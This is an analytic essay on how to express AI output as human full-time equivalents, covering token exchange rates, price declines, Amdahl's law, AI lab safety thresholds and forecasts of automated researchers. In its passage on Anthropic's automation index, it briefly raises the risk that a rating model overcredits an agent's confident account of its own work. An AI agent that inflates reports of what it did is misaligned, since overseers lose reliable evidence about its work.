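|---|---|---|
| Wage | $7,000 ÷ $1,200 | 5.8 |
| Tokens written | 7 billion ÷ 301 ÷ 2.7 million | 8.6 |
| Successful tasks | 10 × 0.4 | 4 |

The last figure is credited labor, before subtracting the time people spend directing the agents and checking their work.

These figures respond to different changes. If token prices fell by half and the agents did the same work, the wage figure would drop to 2.9 and the other two would stay the same. If the agents succeeded at eight tasks instead of four, only the last figure would change.

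The wage-based figure also depends on whose pay one divides by, and higher pay makes the AI appear to replace fewer people. At $50 an hour, the low end of Denain and colleagues' range for software engineers, $7,000 would pay 17.5 people for an eight-hour day. It would pay only one researcher who costs $1.8 million a year, or about $7,000 per workday.

### Pricing chip-hours as labor

Milkweed also converts human labor into chip time. By the post's rough estimate from METR's data, $80 of API use did about 13 hours of human work, or about $6 an hour. Renting an H100 chip from Amazon cost about twice that per hour, so Milkweed concludes that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert labor, on tasks that models can already do.

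Milkweed estimates that the world had about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, which could do 8 million hours of human work every hour. The post compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could add about 1 percent to the workforce. But the chips would run day and night, so they would do as much work each week as about 34 million people working 40 hours each, which would add over 3 percent.

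The bigger problem is that the estimate depends on the rental price of a chip. If an H100 rented for $6 an hour instead of $12 and API prices stayed the same, an hour of human labor would appear to need a full H100-hour. The world's chips would then seem to support half as many workers, even though the chips would be just as fast.

Milkweed also forecasts that if inference costs keep falling at least tenfold a year, there will be enough computing power to do the work of 10 percent of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027. This reasoning works only if prices fall because each task needs less computing. A provider that cuts prices by accepting a lower profit makes more work affordable to its customers without increasing the amount its chips can do.

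### How fast prices are falling

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found in *The plunging price of thought* (2026) that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains how Emberson and Roodman measured the decline. For five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, they found the cheapest model that could reach a given score at each date. They counted the tokens each model used as well as the price per token. For example, OpenAI's o3 could answer 81 percent of the questions on a graduate-level science test at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score at 0.04 cents per question.

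Costs fell fastest just after a model first reached a new level of performance. The average decline was 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later. If those rates continued for a year, costs would fall about 75-fold and 5-fold, respectively. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first provider to reach a level may be able to charge more until competitors catch up, but they did not test this. They also warn that developers may train models specifically for the benchmarks, and that few customers switch every time a cheaper model appears.

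Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute it to economic forces as well as better hardware and algorithms, so one can't convert the whole decline into extra workers per chip, as Milkweed's forecast does. They also found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. A company that always wants the best results may therefore pay more even as the cost of matching last year's results falls sharply.

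Zhu measured changes in list prices across the market, rather than following the cheapest model at each level, and found a much slower decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7 percent a year. Nearly all the improvement came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as older ones. In the first seven months of 2026, the quality-adjusted price did not fall.

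Zhu's data don't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, because every interval includes zero. The data are also weak. Zhu had to apply token counts that Artificial Analysis measured in July or August 2026 to earlier months. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some level in Emberson and Roodman's data, so Zhu says they cannot test the 13-fold decline. The unclear result is therefore no reason to think that tasks have stayed expensive.

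For a buyer who can switch models freely, the 13-fold estimate is more relevant, though it may be too high for work that differs from the benchmarks. If prices fell at that rate, a company spending $7,000 a day would spend about $540 a day on the same work one year later, and its count of AI researchers would fall from 5.8 to 0.45. If it kept spending $7,000 a day and did 13 times as much work, the count would still be 5.8.

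Even on the same date, models with similar scores can have very different prices. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Claude Fable 5 on the firm's index at about a third of the cost. If a company counted its AI workers by what they cost, switching from Fable 5 to Sol could reduce the count by about two thirds with little change in what its agents could do.

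### When it pays to use AI

Cost comparisons are much better for deciding whether to give a task to an AI. An attempt is worth paying for if it costs less than the human time it saves:

cost per attempt < hourly wage × hours saved per attempt

In the earlier example of a four-hour task, the agent saved 28 minutes on average after subtracting the time for set-up, directing and checking. At $150 an hour, 28 minutes is worth $70, so the firm should pay at most that much per attempt, even though paying a person to do the task would cost $600.

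METR found that more than 80 percent of its agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would have cost at $143.61 an hour. At a tenth of the human cost, an attempt at the four-hour task would cost $60 and leave the firm only $10 ahead. Making the agent free would add $60 to that gain, while halving the hour spent checking its work would add $75. Once agents are this cheap, the firm may gain more from making their work easier to check than from paying less for tokens.

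Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether rising costs explain the growth in METR's time horizons. It recalculated the horizons under different limits on the AI's cost relative to a person's, and they still doubled about every three months. This suggests that the growth does not come simply from spending more on AI than a person would cost. Redwood cautions that models may succeed mostly on the tasks that are cheapest for their length, in which case other tasks of the same length could cost more.

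The price trend also helps predict when a task will become worth automating. Suppose an attempt costs $700 and the firm can afford $70. If the number of tokens stays the same, the cost would fall to $70 in about 11 months if prices drop 13-fold a year, but in about four and a half years at Zhu's rate. These estimates apply only to tasks that a model can already do.

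## Task bundles and uneven skills: when no full-time equivalent exists

Most jobs mix tasks that a model can already do with tasks that it can't. A job is a task bundle, a set of tasks that one person does, and an FTE counts whole bundles. To convert an AI into FTEs, an estimator therefore has to compare it with a person on every task in the job. If the AI is much better at some tasks than at others, that comparison often has no single answer.

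### When one number exists

A single number of human workers can describe an AI's output on every workload only if the AI's speed relative to a person is the same on every task. Suppose a translation office handles letters and contracts, and an AI matches its translators' quality on both. If the AI is ten times as fast as a person on both, it is worth ten translators whatever work comes in. If it is 20 times as fast on letters but only twice as fast on contracts, it is worth 20 translators on a day when only letters arrive and two when only contracts do, so the number depends on the mix of work as well as on the AI.

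The other way to get a single number is to fix the workload in advance, as statisticians do when they track consumer prices with a fixed basket of goods. Say half of the office's work, measured in translators' hours, is letters and half is contracts. The AI would do a translator's eight-hour day in 4 ÷ 20 + 4 ÷ 2 = 2.2 hours, so it is about 3.6 times as fast as a person on this workload.

Averaging the two speeds gives 11 instead. That is correct for an AI that spends half its time on each kind of work, but such an AI would get through ten times as much work on letters as on contracts, and the office needs equal amounts. The weights have to match the work the office needs done. The choice of weights strongly affects the result, so an estimate for one office won't apply to another with more contracts.

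### An AI that can do half the job

Fixed weights are not enough if the AI can't do one of the tasks at all. Suppose each unit of a firm's output takes four hours of task A and four hours of task B, so a person makes one unit a day. An AI does task A 1,000 times as fast as a person but can't do task B.

Averaging the AI's speeds on the two tasks gives (1,000 + 0) ÷ 2, or 500 workers for each copy. But on its own, the AI never finishes a unit, so it counts as zero workers. If it joins a team of *N* people, it takes over task A and they spend the whole day on task B. Each person then finishes two units a day, so the team produces as much as 2*N* people did before, and the AI counts as *N* workers.

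*N* is the size of the firm's staff, so the same AI is worth ten workers to a firm of ten and 100 to a firm of 100. Running more copies doesn't help, because a single copy working eight hours a day can do task A for 1,000 people.

The firm might instead keep its output the same and employ half as many people. The AI would then have replaced *N* ÷ 2 workers instead of adding the equivalent of *N*. Both figures are right, because this AI is worth as many workers as it has people working beside it, which is *N* in the first case and *N* ÷ 2 in the second.

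Now suppose someone has to spend an hour checking the AI's part of each unit. A unit takes five hours of human time instead of four, each person finishes 1.6 a day, and the AI is worth 0.6*N*. The hour of checking is only an eighth of the original job, but it removes 40 percent of the AI's value. In general, if a unit used to take *H* hours of human time and takes *h* hours with the AI, the AI is worth

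*N* × (*H* ÷ *h* − 1)

workers. For the eight-hour unit, this gives:

| Human hours left per unit | Team's output | Workers the AI is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | *N* | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6*N* | 0.6*N* |
| 4 | 2*N* | *N* |
| 2 | 4*N* | 3*N* |
| 1 | 8*N* | 7*N* |
| 0.1 | 80*N* | 79*N* |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last part of the job. Automating the first four hours adds *N* workers, while cutting the last hour to six minutes adds 72*N*. If the human time falls to zero, the formula no longer applies, and output depends on how many copies of the model the firm can run and how fast they work. Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million automated researchers is an example of this case, because he assumed a model that could do the whole job.

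### Amdahl's law with many tasks

These results are a case of Amdahl's law, which also explained why an agent that waits for its tools gains little from faster thinking. For a job with any number of tasks, let *w* be each task's share of the human time and let *s* be the factor by which AI cuts that time. Output per hour of human work then rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (*w*₁ ÷ *s*₁ + *w*₂ ÷ *s*₂ + …)

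Anthropic ran into this limit in its own engineering. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code, and Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. *Augment Engineering* (2026), a paper on using several AI tools together, treats human review as a part of the work that automation cannot remove. That is true only if the people in charge insist on human review. The software company that doubled its pull requests, for example, let many more of them through without it.

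Amdahl's law assumes that every unit needs the same amount of every task, but producers can sometimes use more of a cheap task and less of an expensive one. A software firm with almost free code might build five rough versions of a feature and see which one customers like, instead of holding long meetings to choose a design. Economists describe how easily producers can do this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If people can move freely between tasks, a standard production function gives the rise in output per hour as

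(*w*₁*s*₁^(σ−1) + *w*₂*s*₂^(σ−1) + …)^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

When σ is 0, no substitution is possible and the formula is Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, it becomes a geometric average. For the firm with tasks A and B, where people still do all of B, it gives:

| Substitution between tasks | A 10 times as fast | A 100 times as fast | A instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (σ = 0) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Limited (σ = 0.5) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
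| Moderate (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| Easy (σ = 2) | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

The last row is the plain average of the speeds on the two tasks. Anyone who averages an AI's speeds across a job implicitly assumes that the firm can easily make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. There is a ceiling only if σ is below 1. Tests of the AI can't determine σ, because it describes how the firm produces things.

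### Weak links and O-rings

In a weak-link model, σ is below 1, and the scarcest task limits total output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies such a model to the American economy. In the model, machines can fully replace people within a task, and firms switch when the machine becomes cheaper. But if the economy had an infinite amount of every task except one, total output would equal only the output of that one. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices extremely fast while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

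Jones and Tonetti estimate that, task by task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. They also estimate that if private businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Most of the growth came from automating more tasks, and better machines on the same tasks contributed fairly little.

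Their forecasts are correspondingly slow. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite, but only around 2060, after machines take over the last weak links. The numbers are preliminary. They rest partly on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms automated each year, a method Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement".

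Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. When each side expects machines to take over the remaining tasks matters at least as much. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard Jones speak, accepts much of his argument but expects this to happen sooner. Its author predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Jones considers.

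The O-ring model deals with the quality of work instead of its quantity. Economist Michael Kremer proposed it in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, the quality levels of all the tasks are multiplied together, so a firm can't make up for bad work on one task by doing more of it or by hiring more people.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a product needs two tasks, and a worker doing both gets each right 90 percent of the time, so 81 percent of the products are sound. An AI takes over the first task and also gets it right 90 percent of the time. If the worker can now get the second task right 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of the products are sound. That is 10 percent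 more sound products, even though the AI is no better than the worker at the first task.

If the AI got its task right only 80 percent of the time, about 79 percent of the products would be sound, and the firm would do slightly better without it. A thousand copies making the same mistakes would not change that. The value of automating a task also depends on what the worker does with the time saved, so an estimator can't value each task separately and add up the results.

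### Redesigning the job

A common reply is that firms change the rest of the job too. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a stage of production at an electric motor factory where one operator ran a machine that dips circuit boards, soldered the motor cables by hand, and inspected the finished motors. The three steps took 72.6, 162.8 and 83.6 seconds, or 319 seconds in all.

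Soldering took 51 percent of the cycle, so the factory closely resembles the firm with tasks A and B. If soldering had become instant and nothing else had changed, output could have risen to at most 2.04 times its original level under Amdahl's law. A robot took over the soldering, and the factory rearranged the work so that dipping, soldering and inspection could happen at the same time. The operator loaded parts, inspected motors or restarted a machine when needed.

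When the steps overlap, the slowest one determines how quickly the stage can produce motors. Even if the robot took the full 162.8 seconds, the stage could produce a motor every 163 seconds, or 1.96 times as many as before. A robot that does half the job no faster than a person counts as half a worker if judged by speed alone, but it would count as almost a whole worker in the rearranged stage.

Firms can also change when people check an AI's work. If an AI does three tasks in a row, a person may need to check only the final result. When an AI that already does the first and third tasks learns the middle one, it can save more time than a person spent on that task, because two handovers also disappear. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build a theory of automation around such sequences in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*.

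Some bottlenecks in AI research have disappeared quickly. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later.

Choosing what to work on has been slower to change. Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected AI to automate engineering more readily than coming up with ideas. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People who knew the subject better got more work out of Claude for each instruction, which is another reason an agent's worth depends on who is using it.

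The newest evidence comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This supports the reply, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

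METR's other findings are still consistent with weak links. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain on about half of the work that progress requires, and no gain on the rest, would produce that speed-up. The employees may also have overestimated their gains, since the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

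### Rating AI task by task

Researchers can avoid reducing AI's uneven skills to a single number by rating it on each task separately. Economists studying automation usually take their tasks from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the United States. Appel and colleagues calculated what share of each occupation Claude could perform, weighting each task by its importance and by how often Claude succeeded. Claude could do large parts of some jobs, such as data entry and database design.

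An AI that can do a share of a job isn't equivalent to that fraction of a worker. If it could instantly do the tasks that take up 80 percent of the time in a job, it would be worth four workers for each person working full-time on the remaining 20 percent, but it would be worth no workers without those people.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that the existing O\*NET database is too vague for AI research. The first task it lists for computer scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI's researchers drew up their own list of over sixty tasks in six categories. The category for running experiments and deployed systems, for example, includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working.

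They split a task in two whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. This is a good rule for finding bottlenecks, because a broad task can look mostly automated while one part of it still needs a person. They then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work as before |
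| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Make decisions and combine the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and warns that the list could miss important changes. For example, AI systems might not need to write memos summarizing their findings if they can share information in other ways. They might also make progress by methods that look nothing like today's research, which a list of human tasks would mostly miss.

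Completing every task on a list does not necessarily eliminate the job either. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher tried AI on tasks from their own work and forecast when it would succeed at each. One task was moving an article from Google Docs to two websites. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser transferred some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. The researcher gave AI a 50 percent chance of doing the whole transfer by mid-2028, but did not conclude from the forecasts that the job would be gone by early 2029.

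### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of its own research based on Epoch AI's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records.

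The 90 percent figure includes the 26 percent, so only about 64 percent was at level 3. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, can be read as adding the two figures together because it says Claude "also collaborates" on about 90 percent of staff members' work.

Converting the index into a number of workers also requires knowing how much human time is left at each level, so the 26 percent does not mean that Claude does the work of 26 percent of Anthropic's researchers. If Claude saves 90 percent of the human time on work it leads, half on work where it collaborates, and nothing on the rest, people would need 44.6 percent of the original hours, and Claude would be worth about 1.2*N*. If it saves 60 percent and 20 percent instead, the index would be the same, but people would need 71.6 percent of the hours, and Claude would be worth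 0.4*N*.

The index can also rise without any labor saving, if researchers have Claude lead extra experiments that nobody would have run by hand.

Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of AI evaluating AI-generated work. A model might, for example, give too much credit to an agent's confident account of what it did. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large for a small rating error to explain, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way. Comparing the 26 percent with another company's figure would be much less reliable because there is no standard method.

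### Safety thresholds written in workers

AI companies have also used worker equivalents to set thresholds in their safety policies, which can determine the safeguards a model needs. In 2025, one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. One threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

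A threshold of full automation can come too late to catch large increases in output. The AI that does all of task A and none of task B has not automated anyone's job, but it has doubled the firm's output. An AI that left people only six minutes of work per unit would raise output to 80 times its original level, still without crossing the threshold. METR (2026) raised a related objection in May, writing that Anthropic's argument for low risk from automated research missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also found that the staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence, partly because it was small and because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

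The same threshold could also come too early. If entry-level researchers did only 10 percent of a company's research hours, automating their jobs completely would raise output by at most 11 percent, unless the company found a better use for cheap entry-level work.

OpenAI's threshold is defined by the AI's effect on researchers, so the AI does not have to do any whole job. The effect is described in terms of a kind of assistant, but with no figure for how much the assistant adds. If the assistant adds as much as another researcher would, the AI has to halve the human time each piece of research takes, but if the assistant adds half as much, the AI has to save only a third of that time.

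The answer also differs between researchers. An AI that does all the coding is worth nine extra people to someone who spent 90 percent of the day on code, and a quarter of a person to someone who spent 20 percent. OpenAI could use an average, but would have to decide whose work matters most.

Anthropic has since moved to a threshold based on the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy that took effect in July 2026, under which a model crosses the threshold when two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI, not from more computing power or other inputs.

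This avoids deciding how many workers an AI is worth, but the company still has to measure progress and explain its cause. METR's estimate is 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2. The earlier rate may also differ from the baseline in Anthropic's policy. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She says Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

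METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative about risk, which makes such judgments hard for others to check.

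Under the 2025 wording, the same evidence could have led to a different result. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. If entry-level researchers make even a few contributions that AI can't, their job is not fully automated, although progress at the company may already have doubled.

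## Forecasts of how many automated researchers there will be

An AI that can do only part of a job has no fixed value in workers. Forecasters who predict numbers of automated researchers mostly get around this by assuming a future model that can do the whole job. They then have to work out how many copies of it could run, and their calculations take much the same form:

workers = FLOP per second ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per worker)

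The last term is the exchange rate, stated per second instead of per hour. The speed of each copy doesn't appear, because one copy at ten times human speed needs at least as much computing power as ten copies at human speed. Most of the forecasts from 2022 to 2025 fall between 300,000 and a few hundred million workers.

### Reusing the training chips

Most forecasters assume that a developer will run the finished model on the chips it used for training. Training on one token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, because training also involves working backward through the model to adjust its parameters. A developer that trains a model on a trillion tokens therefore uses enough computation to generate about three trillion, whatever the size of the model.

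In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated how much human thinking GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could match if it ran on the same amount of computation used to train it. Training took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and generating a token takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so the same computation could generate about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. A person would have to think nonstop for about 3,400 years to produce that many tokens.

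A developer with enough computing power to train a larger model can also run more copies of it. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a developer gets the most from its computing power by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. With 100 times the computing power, it should therefore train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy needs ten times as much computing power to run, but the developer has 100 times as much, so it can run ten times as many copies.

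In an extreme example from a 2023 report, Davidson supposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can, took 10^36 FLOP to train, a tenth of a year's computing power. Another tenth could then run about 3 trillion copies for a year. More modestly, the summary of Cotra and Piper's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* claims that a laboratory could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold once AI can fully replace its employees. That multiple depends on the size of the staff as well as on how many copies the chips can run. Thirty million copies would be 100,000 times a staff of 300, but only 10,000 times a staff of 3,000.

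Developers may gain less from reusing training chips to run a model than the arithmetic implies. Memory limits text generation more than it limits training, so the chips may achieve a much smaller share of their theoretical speed. Developers also can't run the model on chips that are already training the next one.

### How the cost of a copy grows

Holden Karnofsky made one of the earlier forecasts in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He assumed that developers would use 10^30 FLOP to train the first human-level AI, around 2036, and that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP a second. The training compute would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. He noted that this was 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

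Karnofsky took the 10^14 from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing needs of future AI partly from the human brain. Her central estimate was ten times higher, at 10^15, which would have given him 30 million copies. He chose figures that fit a fairly early arrival of human-level AI, and wrote that her central estimates for both training and running AI would have given a larger population at a later date.

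Steinhardt expected each copy to need more compute to run as training runs grew. He combined two projections to get a training run of 10^28 FLOP in 2030, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under the Chinchilla law, the amount of work the copies could do grows with the square root of training compute, so it would rise about 180-fold, from 3,400 years to 620,000. He multiplied this by four because OpenAI had made GPT-3 four times larger than the optimal size under that law, and got 2.5 million years.

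Steinhardt then allowed for a shortage of training data. If developers could use only high-quality text, the increase since GPT-3 might be eightfold instead of 180-fold. If they also used the best of the text that models generated, it might be 300-fold. He settled on a factor of 100 and a forecast of 1.8 million years of work, with even odds that the answer lay between 400,000 and 10 million. A factor of 100 gives about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with his range.

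For a training run as large as Karnofsky's, Steinhardt would have expected 18 million years of work, compared with Karnofsky's 300 million. Steinhardt's forecast for a training run of 10^28 FLOP implies that each worker would need about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP a second, close to Karnofsky's 10^14. The forecasts differ because Karnofsky used 10^14 for a training run 100 times as large, while Steinhardt would have expected the computation needed per worker to rise tenfold.

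Davidson's 2023 forecast also assumed that each new model would need more compute per copy. He started from an estimate that OpenAI had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 over 115 days, which is about 3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. He inferred from the Chinchilla scaling law that the model had about 500 billion parameters and so needed 10^12 FLOP per token. The training chips could therefore generate 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. He assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times as many parameters as their predecessor and use ten times as much training data, and forecast 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

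In 2024, Aschenbrenner assumed that the cost of a token would stay flat. If chips and better algorithms each contributed a factor of 100 to progress equivalent to 10,000 times more computing power, the model would become 100 times as expensive to run under the Chinchilla law. The cost per token would stay flat if the better algorithms also made the model 100 times cheaper to run.

He supported this with prices. GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. Prices can fall for other reasons, but this was reasonable evidence that models were not getting more expensive to run. If the cost of running a model stays flat, a hundredfold increase in computing power gives 100 times as many copies, compared with ten times as many under Davidson's assumption.

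### One forecast at eight exchange rates

Aschenbrenner also counted 100 tokens a minute as one person, a sixth of Davidson's rate. At Davidson's rate, his 100 million researchers would be about 17 million. The table below shows the effect of changing only the exchange rate, by converting Davidson's 3 million tokens a second at the rates from earlier sections. The third column counts workers who never stop, and the last converts them to people who work 40 hours a week.

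| Basis of the rate | Tokens per human hour | Workers running nonstop | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 4,160 | 2.6 million | 11 million |
| Internal monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 6,000 | 1.8 million | 7.6 million |
| Thinking (Steinhardt) | 30,000 | 360,000 | 1.5 million |
| Writing, speaking and thinking (Davidson) | 36,000 | 300,000 | 1.3 million |
| GPT-5 on METR tasks, fewest tokens | 100,000 | 108,000 | 450,000 |
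| Epoch AI's median for OpenAI | 340,000 | 32,000 | 130,000 |
| GPT-5 on METR tasks, most tokens | 1 million | 11,000 | 45,000 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP a second | 3.6 million | 3,000 | 13,000 |

Estimates for the same chips running the same model range from 3,000 to 2.6 million human-equivalent workers. Even the task-based rates overstate what GPT-4 could do, because it would have failed many of the tasks that GPT-5 completed.

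Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, used the exchange rate differently in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). He first estimated how many tokens the world could generate. The world's AI chips could do about 4 × 10^21 FLOP a second, and he supposed that a quarter of them would train one model for a year and then run it. Under the Chinchilla law, the model would have about 11 trillion parameters. He counted four FLOP per parameter for each token, instead of two, because chips often achieve only about half their theoretical speed:

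10^21 ÷ (4 × 1.1 × 10^13) ≈ 23 million tokens a second

The published calculation has 1.6 instead of 1.1 in its last line. That would give about 16 million, so it is probably a misprint.

Finnveden called the result a rough lower bound. The same chips could run more copies of a model produced by a larger training run, while a smaller run would leave more of the world's chips free to run copies. If each copy ran at 50 tokens a second, 23 million tokens a second would be about 460,000 copies.

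Finnveden argued from this that AI would overtake human researchers while each token still contributed very little. If 50,000 people were doing AI research, AI would match their combined output once 460 tokens did as much as a researcher does in one second, or about 1.7 million tokens for an hour of a researcher's work. GPT-5 needed fewer tokens per hour of human work on METR's tasks, but those tasks were much easier than running a research program. Finnveden's argument assumes that many weak attempts can add up to good research. He acknowledged that if they can't, people would do most of the important work until the models became good enough.

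### Speed in the forecasts

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." His *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the figures behind the phrase: a developer could reuse its training resources to run millions of instances at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. Multiplying the number of instances by their speed gives between ten million and several hundred million human-equivalent workers.

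In 2024, Amodei based his assumed speed partly on a model taking about 20 seconds to write a page. At 500 words a page, that is 33 tokens a second, nearly 30 times as fast as an average typist. But if an hour of human work takes 340,000 tokens, a model at that speed works only about a third as fast as a person. The choice of speed therefore changes his total more than any plausible reading of "millions" does. He also says the instances may have to wait for the physical world or other software.

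Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to run at five times human speed, and wrote that they could therefore do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. This is true only if training also took about 2.4 months, because the work requires as much computation as training and would take the same chips just as long. Elsewhere, Steinhardt allows up to 1.2 years for training. If training took that long, the chips could run 1.5 million workers at human speed or 300,000 at five times human speed, and the work would take 1.2 years in either case.

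A developer can make each copy faster by spreading it over more chips. Steinhardt gives a rule that multiplying the speed by *k*² divides total output by *k*. With *k* = 5, copies would go from five times human speed to 125 times, and total output would fall to a fifth. By this rule, 1.8 million copies would become 14,400, which could do 14,400 years of work in three days. Steinhardt gives 360,000 for both the number of copies and the years of work, which is 25 times too high and would mean that speeding up the copies had raised total output.

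Davidson's 2023 report also gave AI workers a tenfold advantage for speed, a threefold advantage for not sleeping and a twofold advantage for better motivation. Applying the speed advantage to a worker count calculated from total tokens would count speed twice.

### One company's chips or the world's

In AI 2027's compute forecast of April 2025, Romeo Dean expected the leading AI company to have computing power equal to about 15 million H100 chips in the last quarter of 2027, out of about 100 million worldwide. The company would use only 6 percent of its computing power to run automated researchers. Another 35 percent would go to their experiments, because with so much AI labor available, the company would be short of computing power to test ideas. Most of the rest would go to generating training data, training models and serving customers.

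Dean calculated the number of copies from the memory of a specialized chip that he expected the company to design. With 1,000 of these chips, the company could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 each. The faster arrangement produces less than a tenth as many tokens in total, so he assumed the company would choose something in between.

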